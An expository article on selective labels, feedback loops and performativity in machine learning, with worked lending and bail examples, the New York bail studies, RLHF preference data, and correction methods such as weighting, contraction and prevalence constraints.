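# Selective Labels and Feedback Loops: Training on Data Shaped by Past Decisions

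## How earlier decisions determine what data exist

In machine learning, a label is the outcome that developers train a model to predict, such as whether a borrower repaid. Labels are selective when they exist only for cases that received a particular earlier decision. A bank finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them, and a hospital has test results only for patients whom a doctor chose to test. The term comes from *The Selective Labels Problem*, a 2017 paper on bail by Lakkaraju and colleagues. A court can see whether a defendant returns for trial only if a judge released that defendant. People usually want a model to improve on existing decisions, but D'Amour (2025) observes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for judging the model come from those same decisions.

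If the model then takes over the decision, its choices shape the data developers use to train the next model, which creates a feedback loop. Language models have a version of the same problem, because developers train them partly on people's ratings of their responses, and people can only rate responses that a model has produced.

### One loan application

Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a loan. Her application lists her income, debts and credit score, which together make up X. D is the bank's decision to lend (D = 1) or decline (D = 0). Y* is the outcome that would occur if the bank lent, with 1 for a default and 0 for full repayment. Every applicant has a Y*, including those the bank declines. Y is the outcome in the bank's files, which equals Y* when D = 1 and is missing when D = 0. If two declined applicants have the same X, their records are therefore identical even if only one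 of them would have repaid.

Notation differs between authors, sometimes in ways that can mislead. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, write the recorded outcome as Y = ZY*, where Z corresponds to D. The product is convenient in proofs, but it assigns 0 to both declined applicants and borrowers who repaid, so Y can be interpreted only alongside a column for Z. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, use Y* for what the decision-maker cares about, such as creditworthiness, for which default is a stand-in. The gap between creditworthiness and default would remain even if the bank lent to everybody, so it is a separate problem from selective labels.

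Outcomes can be missing for most of the records in a file. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses public records of 390,644 applications made in 2012 to LendingClub, an American online lender. LendingClub rejected 337,277 applications and issued 53,367 loans, of which 8,644 ended in default, a rate of 16.2 per cent. These figures alone cannot establish what the default rate would have been if LendingClub had lent to everyone. It would have been 2.2 per cent if every rejected applicant had repaid and 88.6 per cent if none had. Neither extreme is believable, but ruling out any rate in between requires an assumption or information from elsewhere. The lending decision also affected the features, so X does not mean quite the same thing in the two groups. The file gives the amount requested for a rejected application, but for an issued loan it can give a smaller amount set by the credit department.

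### Propensity, overlap and unobservables

Whether anyone can recover the missing data depends on how the bank decided who got loans. The propensity, e(X) = P(D = 1 | X), is the probability that a case with features X is selected. If the bank lends to 30 of every 100 applicants with a certain income and credit score, each of those applicants has a propensity of 0.3.

Overlap is the condition that every relevant kind of case has some chance of selection, so that e(X) is always above zero. A bank that turns down everyone with a recent bankruptcy violates it, and ten more years of its records would add no recently bankrupt borrowers. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) requires the probability of each decision to be at least some fixed positive number. This minimum matters in practice because a kind of case with a one-in-a-million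 chance of selection has a propensity above zero but will supply hardly any outcomes.

Expertise can itself prevent overlap. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) studies child abuse hotlines, where a call worker decides whether a social worker should visit the home. Overlap, which the paper calls positivity, fails when, for some kind of case, the experts consistently make the decision that hides the outcome. This easily happens where they know enough to judge such cases with confidence.

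Unobservables are facts that influenced both the decision and the outcome but are missing from the data. For example, a loan officer might decline an applicant because he heard over the phone that she is about to lose her job. A fact that affects only the decision does no harm. If the officer lends more freely on sunny days, the weather affects D but not repayment, and it even helps a little by giving some doubtful applicants a chance. Guerdan and colleagues give a more troublesome example, in which a doctor reads live test results that a model never receives.

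Outcomes are missing at random given X if, among applicants with the same recorded features, the accepted and the declined would have defaulted at the same rate:

P(Y* = 1 | X, D = 1) = P(Y* = 1 | X, D = 0).

A bank meets the condition if it decides from the application form alone and keeps the whole form. Despite the condition's name, the decision need not be random. The bank may turn away the riskiest applicants, as long as it judges risk by X and by nothing else that bears on repayment. The condition fails when the bank also uses what Liu, Molinari and Velez call "soft information", which comes from interviews or documents and is not recorded in the data set.

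The same paper describes a lending rule that guarantees outcomes are missing at random given X. The bank computes a probability from X for each applicant, say 0.8 for one and 0.1 for another, then draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each and lends if the number is no higher than the probability. Overlap also requires that the probability never be 0. A bank with a fixed credit-score cutoff uses only probabilities of 0 and 1. Its outcomes are trivially missing at random given X, because applicants with the same score always get the same decision, but it has no repayment data below the cutoff.

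The two conditions are easy to confuse in real cases. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) reanalyses 9,780 applications to a German bank, which accepted 4,000 applicants, of whom 169 defaulted. The bank decided with a scorecard, a points system built from 13 characteristics. The paper describes the missing outcomes as nonignorable (not missing at random) "by construction", because the bank declined the applicants it judged most likely to default. That reason alone does not establish nonignorability. If the bank followed the scorecard exactly and the analyst has all 13 characteristics, then accepted and declined applicants never share the same X, and the problem is a lack of overlap. If staff overrode the score based on a conversation, or if the data lack some of the characteristics, the problem may be selection on unobservables. Where applicants with the same X got different decisions,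 only the declined applicants' repayment records could show directly whether the hidden reason was related to repayment, and those records do not exist.

### Censoring, feedback and performativity

The decisions discussed so far hide outcomes, which statisticians call censoring. When a bank rejects an applicant, their chance of repaying stays the same, but the bank doesn't see whether they would have repaid. Past decisions can also affect which cases appear in the next round of data, and they can change the outcomes themselves.

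Feedback is the effect of decisions on later data. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, reviewed 24 papers on automated decisions and sorted feedback loops by the part of the process that the decision changes. In lending, an applicant's features and outcome enter the training set only if the bank made the loan, so the next model is trained on repayment by people the previous model accepted. Decisions can also affect whose data are collected at all. Speech recognition products have worked worse for non-native speakers. If those speakers stop using them, later recordings will come from native speakers, and the next version may work even worse for non-native speakers.

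Outcomes can be censored without a feedback loop. If a bank trains one model on old records and never retrains it, some outcomes are hidden, but the model's decisions don't affect its training data. Pagan and colleagues point out that retraining doesn't create this kind of loop either if new cases enter the training set regardless of the decision.

Performativity means that the decision, or the prediction behind it, changes the outcome. Pagan and colleagues give the example of a borrower who gets a loan at a higher interest rate because a model rates them as risky. The higher rate makes default more likely. The record is complete because the bank made the loan, but the prediction partly caused the default, and lending to more people would not remove that effect. A single Y* is also not enough to describe the borrower, who may have one outcome at 5 per cent interest and another at 15. The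 formal theory of performative prediction covers shifts in features as well as outcomes, such as when repaying a loan raises the borrower's credit score.

One system can show all three effects. A bank might decline some applicants, charge others more, and retrain its model each year on the loans it made. At the child-abuse hotline, the agency sees the outcome of a home visit only if a call worker requested one, and the visit itself may reduce the risk to the child, as De-Arteaga and colleagues note. If the agency retrains its model on the calls that led to visits, it also creates a feedback loop.

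*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes such a system as a repeated process. In each round, the decision-maker publishes a model, the population's features and outcomes shift in response, and the decision-maker accepts the people whose scores clear a threshold and sees only their outcomes. In one small example, everyone accepted has the label 1. The model that best fits those cases is the most extreme one the example allows. The fit excludes the people below the threshold, whose outcomes might have made the model less extreme.

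### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of responses. Given a prompt, the model assigns a probability to every possible response, and this distribution is its policy. Developers cannot write down a formula for a good response, so RLHF relies on the fact that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, as Lambert explains in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online book on RLHF.

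To collect preference data, developers sample two or more responses to each prompt and ask a rater which is better. The data record only relative judgements, so the preferred response may still be wrong. Some interfaces let raters grade how strongly they prefer a response on a five-point or eight-point scale, though developers often reduce the grade to a win or loss before training. Lambert reports a working assumption in the field that the best responses to compare come from the model being trained or a closely related one. Such data are called on-policy, in a looser sense than reinforcement learning normally uses, while data from other policies are off-policy. In the terms of the loan example, a response's propensity is the chance that a policy produces it and a rater judges it.

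The next stage is to fit a reward model, which scores responses in place of the rater. It gives a number r(x, a) to response a to prompt x. Developers fit it with the Bradley–Terry formula, which statisticians use to rank competitors from the results of paired contests:

P(a preferred to b | x) = exp r(x, a) / [exp r(x, a) + exp r(x, b)].

The predicted chance that a response wins depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give each response a 50 per cent chance, a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73 per cent chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88 per cent. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt would not change the predictions, so a score on its own has no fixed meaning.

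Finally, developers adjust the policy so that its responses score well. With no restraint, the policy could drift towards any odd response that the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model as it stood before this stage. For each prompt, the policy π is to maximise

(average r(x, a) over responses drawn from π) − β × KL(π ‖ reference),

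where β sets the strength of the penalty. KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. To compute it, one takes a response from the new policy, divides its probability under the new policy by its probability under the reference, takes the logarithm, and averages the result over all the responses the new policy would give. Identical policies have a divergence of 0. If the reference gives two responses 50 per cent each and the new policy gives them 90 and 10, the divergence is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, or about 0.37. If the new policy sometimes gives a response that the reference never would, the divergence is infinite.

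The policy that best strikes this balance multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r(x, a)/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If two responses are equally likely under the reference and their scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring one gets 73 per cent of their combined probability when β = 1 and 88 per cent when β = 0.5. A response with zero probability under the reference still has zero probability, however high its score. Developers often repeat the stages, as Lambert notes of Llama 2 and early versions of Claude. When they collect new comparisons on the latest policy's responses, each round of training determines which responses the raters see in the next.

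## How selective labels distort training and evaluation

If a bank's loan officers are good at spotting bad risks, its records will make applicants look safer than they are. Suppose 1,000 people apply with identical records, so X is the same for all of them. Half have a trait that the loan officer can see but that isn't in the file. The default rate is 10 per cent for people with the trait and 30 per cent for people without it. The officer approves 400 people with the trait and 100 without it.

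| | Applicants | Approved | Defaults on record | Refused | Defaults if the bank had lent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the trait | 500 | 400 | 40 | 100 | 10 |
| Without the trait | 500 | 100 | 30 | 400 | 120 |
| All | 1,000 | 500 | 70 | 500 | 130 |

The bank records 70 defaults on 500 loans, a rate of 14 per cent. If it had lent to all 1,000 applicants, 200 of them, or 20 per cent, would have defaulted. Among the 500 it refused, 26 per cent would have defaulted. A model trained on the loans cannot distinguish these applicants, so it will predict 14 per cent for each of them. If the bank then replaces the officer with the model and lends to anyone with a predicted risk below 15 per cent, it will lend to all 1,000 and expect 140 defaults, but 200 borrowers will default.

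The 14 per cent default rate is correct for the people this officer approves, and the bank could keep using it as long as he screened applicants the same way. It is wrong for the people he would have refused, because he is skilled at screening them out. If he had ignored the trait and approved 250 people from each group, the bank would have recorded 100 defaults on 500 loans, which is the true rate of 20 per cent.

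More data of the same kind would not help. With 500 loans, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the default rate runs from about 11 to 17 per cent. With 50,000 loans chosen in the same way, it runs from 13.7 to 14.3 per cent, so the bank becomes more certain of the wrong number. Reweighting by propensity also fails. Each applicant has a propensity of 0.5 given X, so the usual method would count every loan twice, giving 140 defaults among 1,000 people, which is again 14 per cent. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that standard corrections for sample selection often fail even when there are no unobservables.

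Developers normally check a model on a held-out test set of cases they set aside before training. This can catch a model that has merely memorised its training cases, but it can't catch the selection error, because the test cases are also loans that the officer approved. Suppose one model predicts 14 per cent for everybody and another predicts the true 20 per cent. On the approved loans, the first has an average squared error of 0.120 and the second 0.124, so the bank would pick the first. On all 1,000 applicants, the second is more accurate, with an error of 0.160 compared with 0.164 for the first.

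Hospitals face the same difficulty when they test models that predict neurological recovery. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) explains that whether anyone observes a patient's recovery can depend on the prognosis the model is supposed to help doctors make.

### Contraction

*The Selective Labels Problem* proposes a way to compare a model with human decision-makers even when factors missing from the data influenced their decisions. In bail cases, one such factor might be whether the defendant's family has come to court, an example from *Which is more fair*, Stanford Engineering's article about the research. The method relies on some decision-makers being more lenient than others.

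Leniency helps because it leaves fewer outcomes missing. Suppose a second loan officer receives 1,000 applicants just like the first officer's and approves 900, of whom 490 have the trait and 410 lack it. The bank records 172 defaults. Only 100 outcomes are missing, so the true default rate must lie between 17.2 and 27.2 per cent. From the first officer's records, it could be anywhere from 7 to 57 per cent.

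The paper's method, called contraction, starts from the most lenient decision-maker's cases. Suppose a court randomly assigns 100 cases to each of two judges. Judge A releases 90 defendants, of whom 18 miss their court date. Judge B releases 70, of whom 12 miss theirs. To test a model at B's release rate, an analyst ranks A's 90 released defendants by the model's predicted risk and removes the riskiest 20, counting them as jailed. That leaves 70 releases from 100 cases, the same as B. Because A released all 90, the court knows whether each of them appeared. If 10 of the 20 removed defendants missed court, 8 of the remaining 70 did. Combining A's decisions with the model's ranking therefore gives 8 missed court dates per 100 cases, compared with 12 for B.

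The analyst never has to guess what a jailed defendant would have done, because contraction only adds people to those already jailed. The lottery is essential because if the court sent A the minor cases, A's defendants might turn up more often for that reason alone. A must also release a larger share of defendants than the rate under test, so the analyst cannot use A's cases to test a release rate of 95 per cent. A also needs many cases, since with 100 cases per judge, a difference of 4 failures could easily be chance. *Evaluating Decision Makers over Selectively Labelled Data* (Laine, Hyttinen and Mathioudakis, 2020) uses causal modelling to avoid relying on a single lenient decision-maker.

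Contraction also leaves some doubt about how the model would do alone, because A had already jailed 10 people. Suppose the model would have released 4 of those 10 and instead jailed 4 of the final 70, one of whom missed court. The model alone would then have 7 known failures, plus up to 4 more depending on how many of the 4 people A jailed would have missed court. This uncertainty shrinks as the model agrees more closely with A about whom to jail.

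The paper tests contraction on real data from criminal justice, health care and insurance, and reports that it is useful for comparing human decisions with machine predictions in all three. Stanford Engineering describes a medical case in which doctors decide whether a wheezing patient needs a powerful asthma drug. If a doctor sends the patient home without it, the outcome is whether the patient has an asthma attack within two weeks. If the patient gets the drug, nobody learns whether the milder treatment would have been enough. Real data like these can show that contraction is workable, but they lack the outcomes needed to check a model that would have withheld the drug from patients who received it.

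Economists had long used differences between judges in a similar way to estimate the effects of decisions. *Leniency Designs* (2025), a manual for such studies, explains that they need random assignment and that the choice of judge must affect outcomes only through the decision. The second condition could fail in a bail court if lenient judges also send more defendants to drug treatment, because the people they release may behave better as a result of the treatment. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls most earlier uses of several decision-makers heuristic and formalizes the idea. It treats the assigned judge as an instrumental variable, a variable that shifts the decision but has no other connection with the outcome. This requires judges to differ in their decisions even about defendants with the same X.

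### Bail judges in New York

The largest early application was a study of bail in New York City. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) analysed 758,027 defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013. New York law required bail judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to appear in court, so the main model predicts failure to appear, which the paper calls "crime" for short. Judges released 73.6 per cent of the defendants, and 15.2 per cent of those released failed to appear.

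Kleinberg and colleagues trained the model on released defendants and tested it on other released defendants. Given one defendant who failed to appear and one who appeared, the model assigns the first a higher risk about 71 per cent of the time. They point out that this score cannot show whether the model would improve on the judges. Even a very accurate model could add nothing if judges already sorted defendants perfectly into high and low risk, and a weak model could help a great deal if they released people at random.

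The comparison with judges therefore had to rely on their decisions. Judges released 48.5 per cent of the defendants the model ranked in the riskiest 1 per cent, and 56.3 per cent of those released failed to appear. Judges were evidently not picking out a safe minority whose risk the model had overestimated. They may have underestimated the risk, or they may have recognised it and still thought jail too harsh.

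Differences in judges' leniency help to separate these explanations. If all judges ranked defendants as the model does and differed only in how much risk they accepted, a stricter judge would jail everyone a more lenient judge would, plus the next riskiest defendants. Which judge heard a case depended largely on who was working that day, although the courts did not assign judges by lottery. Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges in the same courthouse, month and day of the week, where defendants' recorded characteristics appeared unrelated to the judge's leniency. They sorted the judges into five groups by leniency.

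The most lenient group of judges released 82.9 per cent of defendants, and the next group released 6.6 percentage points fewer. If the second group had jailed people in order of predicted risk, all its additional jailings would have come from the riskiest 12.0 per cent of defendants. Only 33.2 per cent of them did. In the other cases, these judges jailed lower-risk people while releasing others at higher risk. The three strictest groups showed a similar pattern.

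Contraction measures the effect of this misranking. The second group jailed an additional 6.6 per cent of all defendants compared with the most lenient group, which reduced failures to appear by 9.9 per cent. Jailing the same number of people in order of the model's predicted risk would have reduced them by 20.1 per cent. Using the model's ranking, jailing only an additional 2.8 per cent of all defendants would have been enough to achieve the 9.9 per cent reduction.

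### Which gains rest on imputed outcomes

The study's best-known figures come from a more ambitious simulation, in which the model ranks all defendants and judges are assumed to follow it in every case. At the judges' release rate, failures to appear fall by 24.7 per cent. If the failure-to-appear rate stays the same instead, the share of defendants in jail falls from 26.4 to 15.4 per cent, a cut of 42.0 per cent. The published version (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) gives almost identical figures of 24.7 and 41.9 per cent.

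This simulation releases some people whom judges had jailed, so contraction is not enough. Kleinberg and colleagues filled in (imputed) the missing outcomes using those of released defendants with similar records. This imputation assumes that outcomes are missing at random given X. In the loan example, it would assign refused applicants a default rate of 14 per cent, but their true rate is 26 per cent.

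The two headline figures depend on imputation to different degrees. When the release rate is fixed, the model in effect jails a risky defendant who had been released and releases a safer one who had been jailed. Most of the reduction in failures comes from jailing the risky defendant, whose outcome is on record. A 42 per cent cut in jailing, however, requires releasing many people whose behaviour on release nobody observed.

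Differences in leniency between judges limit how wrong the imputed outcomes can be. Suppose the most lenient judges release 80 per cent of defendants at some level of predicted risk. Their cases supply outcomes for people like those whom stricter judges would jail, which leaves the outcomes of the other 20 per cent unknown. In their most pessimistic calculation, Kleinberg and colleagues assumed that everyone in that 20 per cent would fail to appear. The gains were still large, at roughly 14 per cent fewer failures to appear or 19 per cent fewer people in jail, which are about 58 and 44 per cent of the original estimates.

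A replication with 151,461 felony defendants in 40 large American counties gave smaller gains, either 18.8 per cent less crime (here including re-arrest) or 24.5 per cent fewer people in jail. The national data don't identify judges, so the researchers could not use differences in leniency to check the imputed outcomes.

### Private information and judges' other aims

Judges might see signs of risk that are missing from defendants' files, so the people they jail could be more dangerous than the files suggest. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine that judges notice gang tattoos, which the data don't record, and never release a young defendant who has one. Imputation would then give every jailed young defendant the failure rate of young defendants without tattoos, and a policy of releasing all young defendants would look safer in the simulation than it was.

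To look for such effects, they trained a model only on defendants whom the most lenient judges had released, then predicted outcomes for people whom stricter judges had released. If the lenient judges were unusually good at using private information, these predictions would be too low. The predictions closely matched the actual outcomes.

The match is also some evidence that judges in general had no useful private information. In the loan example, the two officers' borrowers have identical records, but 14 per cent of the strict officer's borrowers default and 19 per cent of the lenient officer's, because the strict officer turns away more people without the trait. The New York judges showed no such gap on average. Lenient judges could still have been more skilled and strict judges more selective, with the two effects cancelling out. The test also provides little evidence about defendants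 whom every judge would jail.

Kleinberg and colleagues then trained a separate model to predict the judges' decisions from the recorded facts. Jailing the people this "predicted judge" was most likely to jail worked better than the judges' actual choices. When applied to the defendants released by the most lenient group, it reduced failures by 13.4 per cent, compared with 9.9 per cent for the second group with the same increase in jailing. If judges used unrecorded facts well, leaving those facts out should have made the decisions worse. Part of the improvement might have come from averaging many judges' opinions, but models of individual judges also did better than the actual judges. The researchers conclude that whatever moves judges away from their usual pattern, such as mood or a defendant's appearance, mostly adds noise.

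Selection may still have affected the model's predictions. *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* also uses the near-random assignment of New York bail judges and finds that correcting for the missing outcomes makes predictions more accurate. The model could still greatly outperform the judges, because an imperfect model can rank defendants better than they do.

Another objection is that judges may care about more than court attendance. A judge trying to prevent violence may release a defendant who is likely to miss court but seems harmless. However, Kleinberg and colleagues found that ranking defendants by their risk of failing to appear also reduced other crimes. At the judges' release rate, re-arrests fell by 11.1 per cent, and re-arrests for murder, rape or robbery fell by 13.3 per cent.

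Judges may also care about racial equity. The main model did not use race, and Black and Hispanic defendants made up 90.1 per cent of those it would jail, compared with 88.9 per cent of those the judges jailed. When the researchers barred the model from jailing more Black or Hispanic defendants than the judges had, it kept nearly all of its reduction in failures. The gains also held when the researchers accounted for limited jail space by making the model match the city's release rate in each quarter.

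The data have no information about jobs or families, so Kleinberg and colleagues turned to a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia with 16 judges and 1,920 cases. Half the judges received bail guidelines based on statistical predictions, and these judges moved their decisions towards the guidelines. The researchers argue that judges who were already balancing all their aims well would have ignored the guidelines. This evidence is weaker than the results on crime and race, because judges may follow official guidelines out of deference or to avoid blame.

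### Judges who override an algorithm

The New York simulation compares judges with a model making every decision, but in practice courts usually give judges a risk score and let them overrule it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a large mid-Atlantic US city where judges had worked this way for years. It examines whether each judge's overrides led to less misconduct than following the algorithm at the same release rate, where misconduct means missing court or being arrested for a new crime.

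Selective labels complicate this comparison too, because the algorithm would have released some people the judges jailed. Angelova and colleagues estimated the missing outcomes from differences between judges. Suppose judges who release 80 per cent of defendants with low risk scores see misconduct by 10 per cent of those they release, and judges who release 90 per cent see 11 per cent. Extending that trend in a straight line gives a rate of 12 per cent if judges released everyone in the group. Repeating this for different score cutoffs gives the algorithm's expected results at each judge's release rate.

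The method assumes that the trend continues beyond the most lenient judge, where there are no outcomes, but it doesn't require judges to be equally good at predicting misconduct. Angelova and colleagues got similar results with a more flexible curve, and also when they extended the trend only as far as the most lenient judge and allowed for a range of outcomes beyond that point.

On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent of the usual rate. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the rest did better. Nearly 70 per cent of judges would have done better by choosing at random which recommendations to override.

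The successful judges seem to have had useful private information. Angelova and colleagues used the recorded facts to build a model of each group's decisions. The successful judges outperformed their model, while the less successful judges did worse than theirs. Both groups used the recorded facts in much the same way. In a survey about setting bail, the successful judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The finding from New York that unrecorded facts mostly add noise may therefore be true of the average judge but not of the best ones.

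Jure Leskovec, a co-author of both the contraction paper and the New York study, suggested to Stanford Engineering that proven decision-makers should be given more weight when training machines. That makes sense for a model that imitates their decisions, but it could make a model that predicts outcomes less accurate. A judge with useful information that isn't in the files releases people who are safer than they appear from their files, and the model would learn from those cases to underestimate the risk of the people that judge kept in jail.

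## Methods for learning when outcomes are missing

To correct for missing outcomes, developers must add something that a bank's records lack, such as an assumption about how loan officers decide, a known fact about the population, or a batch of new loans. Methods that are easier to apply generally require more assumptions.

### Weighting and doubly robust estimation

Inverse-propensity weighting relies on overlap and on outcomes being missing at random given X. Each accepted case represents similar cases that the bank refused. If the bank lends to one in five applicants with a certain record, each of those loans counts five times. The estimated default rate among all n applicants is

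(1/n) × Σ DᵢYᵢ / e(Xᵢ),

where refused applicants add zero to the sum.

Suppose 500 applicants have high credit scores and 500 have low ones. The bank lends to 80 per cent of the high scorers, and 20 of these 400 borrowers default. It lends to 20 per cent of the low scorers, and 25 of these 100 borrowers default. The recorded default rate is 45 out of 500, or 9 per cent. Dividing each group's defaults by its acceptance rate gives an estimate of 20/0.8 + 25/0.2 = 150 defaults among all 1,000 applicants, or 15 per cent. This estimate is correct if, within each group, accepted and refused applicants were equally likely to default.

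Developers can use the same weights in training by multiplying each loan's error by 1/e(X). A flexible model may not need them, because it can learn from the unweighted loans that high scorers default 5 per cent of the time and low scorers 25 per cent. The weights matter more when a model is too simple to fit both groups, or when developers want to estimate its average error across all applicants.

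Small propensities make the estimate unstable. If applicants of one kind have a true default rate p and a propensity e, each adds p/e − p² to the variance of the sum. With 1,000 applicants, a default rate of 20 per cent and a propensity of 0.5, the estimate has a standard error of 1.9 percentage points. With a propensity of 0.01, the bank makes about ten loans and each counts for 100 applicants, so a third default would raise the estimate from 20 to 30 per cent. The standard error rises to 14.1 points, and the bank would need about 55 times as many applicants to bring it back to 1.9. Analysts sometimes cap the weights, but a cap of 20 applicants per loan would give this group only a fifth of its proper weight.

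Doubly robust estimation adds a model, m(X), of the default rate among accepted applicants. The estimate is

(1/n) × Σ [ m(Xᵢ) + Dᵢ(Yᵢ − m(Xᵢ)) / e(Xᵢ) ].

The doubly robust estimator starts with the model's average prediction for all applicants, then corrects it using the weighted errors on actual loans. Suppose a crude model predicts a 9 per cent default rate for everyone. It predicts 36 defaults on the high scorers' loans, 16 more than occurred, and 9 on the low scorers' loans, 16 fewer than occurred. Dividing these errors by the groups' approval rates, 0.8 and 0.2, gives a correction of −16/0.8 + 16/0.2 = 60 extra defaults per 1,000 applicants, which raises the estimate from 9 per cent to the correct 15 per cent.

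The estimate is also correct if m(X) is right and the propensities are wrong. If the model predicts 5 and 25 per cent, its errors cancel out within each group, so the correction is zero whatever the weights. The method fails when both parts are wrong. If the bank combines the crude model with a propensity of 0.5 for everyone, the estimate stays at 9 per cent. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) uses estimators of this kind and shows that the extra error depends on the product of the two models' errors. If each is off by a tenth, the product is only a hundredth. The estimate is still imprecise when propensities are small. In the example with ten loans, even a perfect m(X) reduces the standard error only from 14.1 to 12.6 points.

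Neither method removes bias from unobservables. Double robustness protects against a badly fitted model, but not against a variable missing from the data. For the loan officer who could see a trait missing from the files, both methods still give a default rate of 14 per cent instead of the true 20. If the files recorded the trait, the bank would know that he approved 80 per cent of people with it and 20 per cent of people without it. Weighting the 40 defaults among approved applicants with the trait and the 30 among those without it would then give 40/0.8 + 30/0.2 = 200 defaults per 1,000 applicants, the correct figure.

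### Filling in labels where experts agree

Weighting also fails where the bank never lends, because there are no loans to weight. In 2018 De-Arteaga and colleagues proposed filling such gaps with the judgement of the experts who created them. Developers first train a model to predict the experts' decisions, which are on record for every case. Where the predicted chance of selection is below a small number ε, they treat the experts' decision as the outcome:

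training set = {(x, y) : D = 1} ∪ {(x, experts' label) : P(D = 1 | x) < ε}.

Developers can fill in missing outcomes for cases that decision-makers would almost always treat the same way. For example, they can assign the label "no foster placement" to a child abuse hotline call that workers would almost never investigate, or "default" to a loan applicant whom bank officers would almost always refuse. They can then use inverse-propensity weights for the remaining cases.

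De-Arteaga and colleagues tried this with ε = 0.05 on the first call about each of 47,305 children in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The added labels made no difference to the model's overall ability to rank calls by risk, probably because workers dismissed few calls with such confidence. The labels helped on partly synthetic data, in which the researchers treated every call with a 90 per cent or lower chance of investigation as correctly dismissed by workers. That experiment shows that a model can learn what experts know, but the researchers assumed that the experts were right.

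Agreement among experts is harder to detect when only one expert assesses each case. A model might confidently predict a decision only because the same expert handled all the similar cases. In 2021 De-Arteaga and colleagues addressed this by estimating how much each prediction would change if one expert's past decisions counted slightly more. They treat experts as agreeing on a case only if the prediction is confident and doesn't depend heavily on one or a few experts.

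They tested the method on emergency-department records with 20 simulated experts. The aim was to identify patients who needed priority care, but the recorded outcome was hospital admission, and some of these patients weren't admitted. Every patient had a recorded outcome, so the simulations test whether experts' decisions can compensate for a poor label and give only indirect evidence about missing labels. A model trained on admissions had about a 0.80 chance of ranking a patient who needed priority care above one who didn't. Using the experts' decisions where they agreed raised this to about 0.86, even when the experts often misjudged other patients.

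If the experts share a bias, the method can do worse than a model that ignores them. When all the experts turned away 80 per cent of the women who needed priority, the method still scored 0.807, because decisions about these women varied too much to count as agreement. When every expert turned away every woman, the score fell to 0.602, below that model's 0.795. Similarly, if all of a bank's officers refused everyone from one neighbourhood, the method would label all those applicants as defaulters.

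No one can tell from the data whether experts agree because they are right. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest checking how the method changes each group's selection rate. In the simulation where the method failed, the gap between women's and men's rates shifted by 59 percentage points, compared with 10 to 21 points under the milder biases. A large shift might also be a proper correction of a biased label, so someone who knows the field has to judge it.

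Information missing from the record has little effect on the labels that the method adds. If workers base their decisions on something they hear on the phone, calls with the same record get different decisions, and the method doesn't add labels to those calls. Any bias in the recorded outcomes remains.

### Known facts about the population

Health agencies often know roughly how common a disease is, even though doctors test only some people for it. Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2023), in *Domain constraints improve risk prediction when outcome data is missing*, use such facts to limit what could be true of untested patients. Their model allows for a hidden factor Z, such as how ill a patient looks, that affects both the disease risk and the doctor's decision to test:

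- risk score: r = X·β + Z
- chance of disease: sigmoid(r)
- chance of a test: sigmoid(αr + X·λ)

The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability, and X·β is a weighted sum of the recorded features. The number α measures how strongly risk affects testing. The weights λ represent other influences on testing, such as a policy of inviting women over a certain age.

Many different values in these equations fit the data about equally well, so the researchers add two constraints. The prevalence constraint fixes the overall disease rate at a figure from public health statistics. The expertise constraint sets λ to zero for at least one feature, so that feature affects testing only through risk. A patient's height, for example, probably doesn't make a doctor more likely to order a cancer test unless it changes the risk of cancer.

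Balachandar and colleagues applied the model to breast cancer in 54,746 younger women in the UK Biobank, a large British health database. Over ten years, 51 per cent of the women had a mammogram, and 3 per cent of those tested received a diagnosis. The researchers set the overall rate at 2 per cent, which implies a rate of about 1 per cent among untested women. Without this constraint, the model's estimates of cancer risk rose with age and then fell, contrary to medical evidence. Britain doesn't routinely invite women under 50 for screening, so the younger women who get tested tend to be at unusually high risk.

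Among tested women, 6.0 per cent of the fifth with the highest predicted risk had cancer, compared with 1.8 per cent of the lowest fifth. The researchers checked the predictions for untested women using those who came to a later follow-up visit, and found rates of 4.1 and 1.6 per cent. This is good evidence that the model can rank untested women by risk, though women who return may differ from those who don't. The researchers also tested the model by withholding family history from it. A family history of breast cancer was about twice as common among women with the highest estimates of the hidden factor (15.6 per cent) as among those with the lowest (7.5 per cent).

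The prevalence figure has to be accurate for the people in the data. If the true rate in this group were 2.5 per cent instead of 2, the implied rate among untested women would be about 2 per cent instead of about 1. Prevalence also fixes only the average risk, so the method relies on the form of its equations and on the expertise constraint to identify which untested women are at risk. In simulations on 200 synthetic data sets, both constraints generally made the estimates more accurate, but the researchers generated those data from the same equations that the method assumes.

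### Differences between decision-makers

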